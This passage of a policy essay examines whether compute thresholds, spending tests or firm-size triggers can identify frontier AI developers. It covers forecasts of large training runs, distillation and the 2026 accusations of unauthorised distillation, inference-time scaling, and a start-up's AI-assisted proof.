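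The third column shows why a moving threshold looks attractive. A threshold always set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover about 11 new models in 2030 in the median scenario, close to Kumar and Manning's estimate of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. The number stays low because few developers can afford training runs close in size to the largest.

But a line set as a fraction of the largest training run can exempt a competitor's equally capable model when that largest run is inefficient. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so a line at a tenth of that would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below it, although it scored in the same range as Grok-3.

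There seems to be no public model-by-model count for late 2026 that could test the forecast of about 30. The most detailed list, from mid-2025, is also from Epoch AI. It contains 33 models that Epoch AI believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, but the estimates exceed 10^26 for only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a plausible range that starts at half the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's median forecast was ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, which would have required fivefold growth in about six months. Epoch AI's overview of its data lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3.

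The forecasts may be too high for the near term because developers have found other uses for their compute. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the big companies have put a lot of it into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long and expensive pretraining runs. The article adds that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's forecast doesn't explicitly include algorithmic progress, because Epoch found little evidence about how better algorithms affect investment. If better algorithms lead developers to postpone larger runs, fewer models will cross the compute line, and those just below it will be more capable.

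The 2025 list already shows signs of this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold that California later adopted. For OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI could say only that they had probably passed 10^25. If these estimates are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered two models in mid-2025 and missed at least one from a leading developer. Europe's threshold, by contrast, covered too many models. The 33 models above it came from twelve developers, including the oil company Aramco and Inflection, a start-up whose two listed models were at or barely above the threshold.

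All these numbers are uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute. Only nine of the 33 estimates carry Epoch AI's "high-precision" label, and the institute couldn't rule out another 22 models. It often inferred compute from benchmark scores when it lacked technical details. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute line.

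### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this in their defence of compute thresholds. In their view, a threshold should be used only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs, and regulators should revise the threshold as the technology changes. Training compute suits the first step because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens. A capability test can't be run until there is a model, which may already be dangerous. The calculation also costs almost nothing, so the great majority of developers could establish that they are exempt without paying for an evaluation.

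It is less clear whether a regulator could check the calculation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys ways to monitor training through hardware and finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a rough check on runs in rented data centres, but the largest developers also train on their own chips. The lack of verification may be tolerable for large, visible companies, since staff and investors would know about a false report. It is a bigger problem when a developer is unknown and close to the line.

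In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led Cohere's research lab, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, as smaller models repeatedly outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so they have no good basis for choosing a particular number of operations as the point where danger begins. When she wrote, no deployed model had reached the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. She took this as a sign that the threshold rested on beliefs about future models and did nothing about harm from existing ones. If governments use thresholds at all, she recommends that they adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

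Epoch AI found that it could estimate training compute from benchmark scores to within about a factor of two among language models of similar efficiency. This suggests that at any one time a regulator can infer something about capability from compute, which is all a filter needs. But Epoch declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithmic progress since the reference models would have made its compute look too high. It also declined to use it for reasoning models. Hooker is right that the relationship between compute and capability shifts, and it shifted enough to matter within about a year.

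Heim and Koessler can reply that regulators should therefore update the number. How well this works depends on whether the threshold covers too many models or too few. Covering too many is a minor problem when the threshold is used as a filter, because a harmless model that crosses it only has to go through one round of tests. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and testing them all would be expensive but feasible. Regulators could also raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to move the European one to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

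Under-coverage is harder to correct, because no later test catches a model that the filter has missed. Barnett argues for lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, but with *a* at 10, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 within two years. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. A regulator who kept lowering the threshold to cover dangerous models would soon be screening hundreds or thousands of models, most of them harmless. Screening would then no longer be cheap, and low cost is the main argument for the filter.

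Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that future frontier models will probably pass any compute threshold drawn today. They think the more likely problem is that the threshold will also come to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. Some leading models were apparently still below 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, which fits this view imperfectly. But such gaps in coverage may not last. A developer whose largest run used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 after about eight months if its runs grew fivefold a year, and after about fourteen months if they grew 2.5-fold.

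The concession weakens the case against compute thresholds for a law aimed at the moving frontier. An outdated threshold still covers the leading developers if their training runs keep growing past it, and legislators could exempt everyone else by raising the threshold or adding a second test, without abandoning compute. The leaders' growing runs don't help a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, because other developers may reach that level without ever training a model large enough to cross the threshold.

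## Distillation and capability taken over from other models

A developer can reach a capability without a large training run of its own by training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Much of the computation behind the student's ability went into the teacher, often at another company, so a compute threshold applied to the student does not count that computation.

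### From teacher to student

The developer has the teacher answer a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, ideally with its reasoning written out. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. The training method is the same as in pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Someone who can run the teacher directly can train the student to match all of these probabilities, including those of likely tokens that the teacher did not output. This gives the student more information than the text alone. Outsiders who use a model through a paid service usually see only its text, so they have to use the simpler method of training on that.

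In a post written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into training the teacher, running it to generate outputs, and training the student. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

Suppose a teacher model with one trillion parameters was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Another developer pretrains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then trains it on 200 billion tokens generated by the teacher. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six in training, because the teacher's parameters aren't adjusted.

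| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Training the student on the outputs | 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 | 3.6 × 10^22 |

The student's own training takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of California's threshold and less than a fifth of Europe's. Adding the generation step brings the total to 2.2 × 10^24, still far below both. The example already assumes a lot of generation, with 22 percent as much compute as the student's pretraining. Epoch AI puts the share at about 25 percent for Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for its heavy use of machine-written text, and calls that relatively extreme. The student would exceed either threshold only if the teacher's own training were also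 counted.

### How much the student keeps

Two experiments from early 2025 showed how cheaply a student model can acquire a teacher model's reasoning ability. As its R1 paper describes, DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, the same size as one of the students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

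| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The larger student kept most of the teacher's ability and easily beat the model that learned by trial and error. The smallest student kept much less. DeepSeek's researchers also cautioned that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If they are right, distillation helps developers catch up with the frontier more than it helps them move past it.

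The s1 study, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, used far less data. The team selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected answers with written-out reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, over 100,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. So few examples could hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, so they probably trained it to make better use of what it had already learned.

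The general size of the savings is harder to estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected earlier results. In one, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60 percent less compute, or 2.5 times less. In others, the student used 10 or 50 times less compute than its teacher. These ratios measure different things, since a student that uses much less compute than its teacher may also perform worse. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about ten times, but note that the experiments were not designed to measure this.

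Researchers also disagree about whether a student model improves only on the tasks it was trained on. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its style. More careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

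Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a more worrying result from the company's own research: a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the teacher's outputs contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which helps with almost everything. This could fit with the 2023 result, because recent students start from much stronger base models and learn from written-out reasoning as well as finished answers. But Anthropic gives no test scores or model sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear.

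### The disputes of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models. The disputes concern companies that distil someone else's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

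The numbers then grew quickly. In June, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a campaign larger than the three earlier ones combined. Anthropic's September report gives these counts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
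| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

If we assume that each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,300 tokens, the total would be about 200 billion tokens, as in the worked example.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu had Claude grade its models' outputs and write training tasks. The usual count of a student model's training compute also omits the grader's computation. Epoch AI makes the same point about reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

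The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and describes distillation as the "critical core" of how they develop models. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent, however. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1.

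Chen and Zhang (2026) covered Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba for China's state-run Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote the article. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well, saying it had trained on Claude transcripts bought from resellers.

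The sharpest exchange was over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

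Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed to K3's pretraining. They don't rule out its use in a late round of fine-tuning, which can be quick. The s1 team's fine-tuning took less than half an hour. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether Fable was used this way. In the ten days of Moonshot's relayed traffic it describes, the vast majority of requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, not to Fable. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but only Moonshot could know how much they improved K3.

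### Repairs to the compute count

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a recital to the EU AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" in a model's cumulative training compute, so the student's total already covers more than its own training. In the worked example, this adds the 4 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the teacher's outputs. The teacher would have to generate about 3.8 trillion tokens, 19 times as many as in the example, before the total passed 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos find nothing in the Act that deals with the compute used to train the teacher.

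Under a separate rule in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a stricter threshold for the United States, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They derived the figure from a scaling law, as roughly the smallest amount of extra training that produces a statistically detectable improvement. The s1 team nearly doubled its model's AIME score with less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute. Both thresholds are useful against a developer who continues ordinary pretraining and calls it something else, but they are far too high to catch this kind of distillation.

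Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways a law could address distillation. It could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the compute threshold, however little compute the student used. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. If distillation reduced compute tenfold, the American threshold would fall to 10^25 FLOP and the European one to 10^24. The student in the worked example would then be covered in Europe but not in the United States.

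The rule about large teachers addresses the problem directly, but it would cover too much. If the Gemini model used for s1 had exceeded the threshold, the rule would have treated a university project as frontier development because of 1,000 examples. Legislators could exempt student models that use only a small amount of teacher output, but s1 suggests that even a small amount can produce large gains. Lowering the threshold avoids that difficulty, but it depends on a savings factor that experiments have estimated at anywhere from 2.5 to 50.

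Both repairs also require regulators to know that distillation took place. Ansari notes that governments that rely on self-reported compute have no independent technical way to check for distillation either. A company that obtained its training data through thousands of false accounts is unlikely to report the distillation.

According to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed this coverage when the state adopted California's definitions. Even under the original Act, a small company distilling a large company's model would have been exempt because of the $100 million spending test, so the clause mattered mainly for large developers' own small models.

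### Where a firm-size test helps

A developer-level trigger handles distillation best when large developers distill their own models. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers increasingly distill large models into smaller ones because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could exploit distillation by training a teacher model above the compute threshold, keeping it off the market, and selling only a student model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would still cover that developer if it spent enough on AI research and development. California's law would cover it too, because training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

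A law that covers a company may not cover the student models it distills. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP isn't a frontier model under New York's definition, so the company could release it without a transparency report, even if it had most of the teacher's ability. To avoid this gap, a law would have to apply its duties to all of a covered company's capable models, whatever their training compute.

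Alibaba and Xiaomi, both among the accused companies, have revenues many times the $500 million threshold in the state laws. A joint trigger could still miss them if their distilled models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, while a purely developer-level trigger would cover them wherever the law had jurisdiction.

A start-up, however, could build the student model in the worked example without coming near any of the current thresholds for compute, revenue or AI spending. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the model would cost less than $2 million to train.

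Supporters of developer-level triggers can reply that the law should require the teacher model's developer to guard the model's outputs. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily by looking for suspicious patterns of requests, asking some users to prove their identity, and having Claude summarise its reasoning so that copied transcripts are less useful for training. California's law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but distillers don't need the weights.

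Safeguards have some effect on distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards were spoiling the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. A distiller can choose the least protected of several capable models, so one careful company can't solve the problem alone. This is a good argument for putting the same duty on every leading developer, and a developer-level trigger is a natural way to do it.

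Guarding outputs can harm honest customers, and some outputs will get out anyway. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, which would also give worse answers to honest customers wrongly suspected of distilling. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Distillation from transcripts bought from resellers is even harder to stop because the original requests may have come from real users with ordinary questions. Anthropic also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, so a developer that blocks most of a campaign may still leave the distiller with most of the benefit.

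Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight teacher model privately and read its full output probabilities, so the developer has no accounts to close or requests to inspect. The American agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights. A duty on the developer can affect such a model only before its release.

A student can also become an open-weight teacher. DeepSeek published the parameters of R1 and its six students, under terms that allow others to distil R1. If a company distils a closed frontier model and publishes the student, later developers can distil that student without contacting the original company. The rule about large teachers would miss these developers too if it applied only to the immediate teacher, because that teacher would be below the threshold.

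## Inference-time scaling and compute spent outside the main training run

A finished model can gain capability without further training. Its results often improve when its user, or the company running it, uses more computation on each task, but the count of training compute stays the same.

### How extra computation improves an answer

The simplest method of inference-time scaling is to let the model write more before it answers. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so earlier steps, checks and corrections all influence the final answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts showing that the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer each question. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic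 scale, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute.

A user can also have the model attempt the same problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. But someone still has to pick out a correct attempt. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof line by line, but it can't check an essay that way. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, therefore expects extra inference to help most with tasks that have easily verified answers and tasks that take people a long time. Cyberattacks probably fit this description better than biological weapons do, because an attacker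 can see at once whether an intrusion worked, while testing a pathogen takes a laboratory.

Finally, a developer can run many copies of a model in parallel, each working on one part of a larger task. Training compute is the same for a thousand copies as for one, since they share the same parameters. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because the small ones took less compute to train.

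OpenAI's o1 family showed early on that a strong reasoning model could fall far below a compute threshold. A Microsoft research paper put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this figure could be mistaken. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 FLOP. Leading models at the time seem to have used around 15 trillion, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025). A few months after o1, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

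OpenAI also showed that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o1-mini and an early version of o1 scored 8 to 13 percent, while o3 scored 76 to 88 percent, depending on the setting. Because o3 was also a better-trained model, inference alone can't explain most of that gap.

By 2026, people were using far more computation on single tasks. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation. The work took 36 million tokens and over 110 drafts, and produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year.

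### How much training extra inference can replace

Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much compute in pretraining. An earlier version of his paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a single rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

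Under this rule, ten times the inference is worth about five times the pretraining. The table uses the rule and both ends of Ord's range to show how much extra inference each model below California's threshold would need on a task to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Training compute | If tenfold inference is worth 10 times the pretraining | If worth 5 times | If worth about 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
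| 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 times | 19,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The largest numbers in the table are probably unachievable, because gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude and developers then need new techniques to go further. The rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute is also uncertain, because the estimate comes from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed, and the earlier one was about board games. But the top row alone is a problem for a compute threshold, because a model just at Europe's threshold could perform like one at California's if its user used 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer.

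In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the training-compute threshold approach. By October he wrote only that it complicates these thresholds, and that legislators need not abandon them. He reasoned that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those with large training runs.

This reply works well for a law that targets the most capable models at any given time, because the ranking of models stays roughly the same if every developer can multiply its inference. It works less well for a law that targets a fixed level of danger, since a smaller model can reach that level whenever someone pays for enough inference.

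The cost of inference also limits large users more than small ones. If a model needs 100 times as much inference on every task, a given stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so serving millions of customers becomes very expensive. This helps firms with many chips keep their lead in mass deployment, and it makes stolen or published weights worth less to anyone who wants to operate on that scale. It gives much less protection against a small group seeking help with one weapon, which has only a few tasks to pay for. Ord concludes that more models could become good enough for that kind of misuse.

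### Why legislators can't simply add inference to the count

Adding the compute spent on any one task to a model's training total would make almost no difference. If the model in Schwartz's project used a trillion parameters for each token, processing 36 million tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of California's threshold.

Counting all of a model's inference would be the opposite mistake. Commercial frontier models apparently use more compute in deployment than in training, according to Forethought. Since processing a token takes about a third as much compute in deployment as in training, deployment compute exceeds pretraining compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 billion 1,000-token answers. A popular but weak model could pass the threshold while a stronger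 one with few users stayed below it. A developer also couldn't know before release whether its model would be covered.

Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. He admits that this would make the rule more complex and its boundary less clear. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, nearly all frontier companies had adopted o1's approach by mid-2025, so a second threshold for reasoning models could become a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

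In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European, British and revoked American compute thresholds do not address inference. The duties that a threshold triggers can still cover inference. For example, the European code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks, but only for models that the law already covers.

### Inference during training

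Developers also run models to train them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts that a program then scores, and writing them is inference. Producing synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to train on, is also inference. Ord separates these uses from inference at deployment because they have very different implications for governance. A count of training compute can include inference during training, but it leaves out inference at deployment.

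If the law counts post-training compute, a compute threshold may work better than before. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. Ord estimates that post-training used approximately 10^26 FLOP, enough to reach California's threshold without counting any pretraining. This doesn't seem to have improved performance much, which Ord attributes to the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many people in the industry expected powerful reinforcement-learning methods to need much less compute than pretraining. If that expectation is right, a model could improve greatly while its compute count barely rose.

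A developer can also use inference to improve a model repeatedly. To build AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, Google DeepMind combined a network that suggested moves with a search through possible continuations. Running the program this way took much more computation, but it played better. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network had learned enough from the search to play at a professional level without it.

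Ord thinks language-model developers might be able to do the same, but he is unsure whether it would work, and in October 2025 he noted that no company had yet succeeded. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best model before anyone outside knew. The computation would count towards the European threshold, but Ord notes that the law requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. He sees this loss of transparency as a possible argument for regulating companies rather than models. A rule triggered by a company's size could require regular reports on its unreleased models.

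### What counts as training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that anyone defining training compute has to answer. Their own paper counts only compute used before reinforcement learning and other post-training. SB 53 also counts post-training and other "material modifications", as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, but this leaves most of the listed questions unanswered.

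| Question | What SB 53's wording settles |
|---|---|
| Does the compute used to generate synthetic data count? | Not clear. Attempts that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning seem to count, but text from a separate model may not. |
| If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the lost compute count? | Not clear. The original training run could include the discarded part or leave it out. |
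| Does an experimental technique count if it brings no improvement? | Not clear. A developer could argue that the change was not material. |
| If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count? | Partly. Later updates to the parameters seem to count as modifications. Ordinary use between updates does not obviously count. |
| If one model designs the architecture of another, does the second inherit the first one's compute? | The wording gives no basis for this, so probably not. |

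New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, so they have the same gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could fill such gaps differently, leaving a model covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers near the threshold would have reason to choose the reading that kept them below it, and regulators might respond with intrusive audits of training records.

These ambiguities matter less for a company that has already trained one model well above 10^26 FLOP, because it is a frontier developer however a court resolves them. If it then used that model to design an equally capable successor that took less compute to train, duties that apply to the company would still hold. But duties that apply only to frontier models might not cover the successor, just as they might not cover a distilled model.

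A purely developer-level trigger avoids all five questions. For example, if coverage under the law depends only on how much the company spent, it doesn't matter whether a failed run counts as training compute.

### The falling cost of running a model

Extra inference is a bigger problem because it is getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

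Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 750-fold, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

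The estimate measures the cost of running models, not of training them, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also makes clear. It is therefore not another estimate of *a*, the yearly gain in training efficiency. Running costs can fall while training costs rise, for example if a developer spends more on training a small model so that it is cheaper to run.

The falling cost of inference matters for regulation mainly because more people can afford inference-heavy work. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that takes $1 million of inference today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The trend may not hold for the hardest work, since Roodman measured scores on fixed tests. But if it holds even roughly, a law can't identify dangerous users by their inference spending, because the amount needed for any given result falls too quickly.

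### Whether a firm's spending includes inference

A spending test covers inference only if the law treats inference as part of developing AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts spending on activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models. That clearly includes inference used in reinforcement learning or to generate training data, but probably not inference used to answer customers' questions, because by then the company is selling a model it has already developed.

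Internal use is harder to classify. If a company runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write code and test ideas for its next model, that seems to be activity intended to develop a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. This could be just as risky, but the spending would not count. If the same copies did both kinds of work, the company would have to divide their cost between the two uses.

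How spending is classified could decide whether a firm is covered. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI, 70 percent of it on development. Its covered spending is $2.1 billion, well above the $1 billion threshold in the sample wording. If it shifted most of its computing to serving customers and cut the development share to 30 percent, covered spending would fall to $900 million and the firm would no longer be covered, even though its systems might have become more capable. The FRONTIER Act's definition of development expenditure could lead to a similar dispute.

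Legislators could avoid the problem by counting all of a firm's spending on AI compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compute-spending test as one option, but they don't specify whether it should include inference. A test based on total spending would also cover cloud companies and large businesses that only run other firms' models, unless the law applied only to firms that develop models. Revenue is a partial substitute because customers pay for the inference they use, but it excludes a firm's internal use.

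Once a firm is covered, its duties can extend to inference that did not count toward the trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine a company's internal deployment as well as its public products, since a model can cause harm without leaving the company. The accounting question is therefore unlikely to matter much for the largest developers, which spend enough on development to pass the threshold however a court interprets it. It matters more for firms near the threshold and for firms that use a lot of inference but train no models.

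### A frontier result from a small firm

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, launched on 1 September 2026 (PSI, *Introducing Physical Superintelligence*, 2026). On 6 November it announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central problem in quantum computing theory that had been open since 2008. The theorem establishes that, for most strings of bits, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about the string with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) points out that this limits only reads of the data, not total computing time.

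PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company's research system, running instances of a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then had the system work on related problems, and while doing so it improved the original result twice. Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that some specialists had organised their whole research programmes around it.

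PSI did not need its own training run for this. If it only runs other companies' models, no threshold based on compute, training cost or development spending covers it. It is also very unlikely to have passed $500 million in revenue within a few months of its launch. The proof is harmless, but a start-up could use a similar system to find software flaws, where it is also easy to check whether an attempt has worked.

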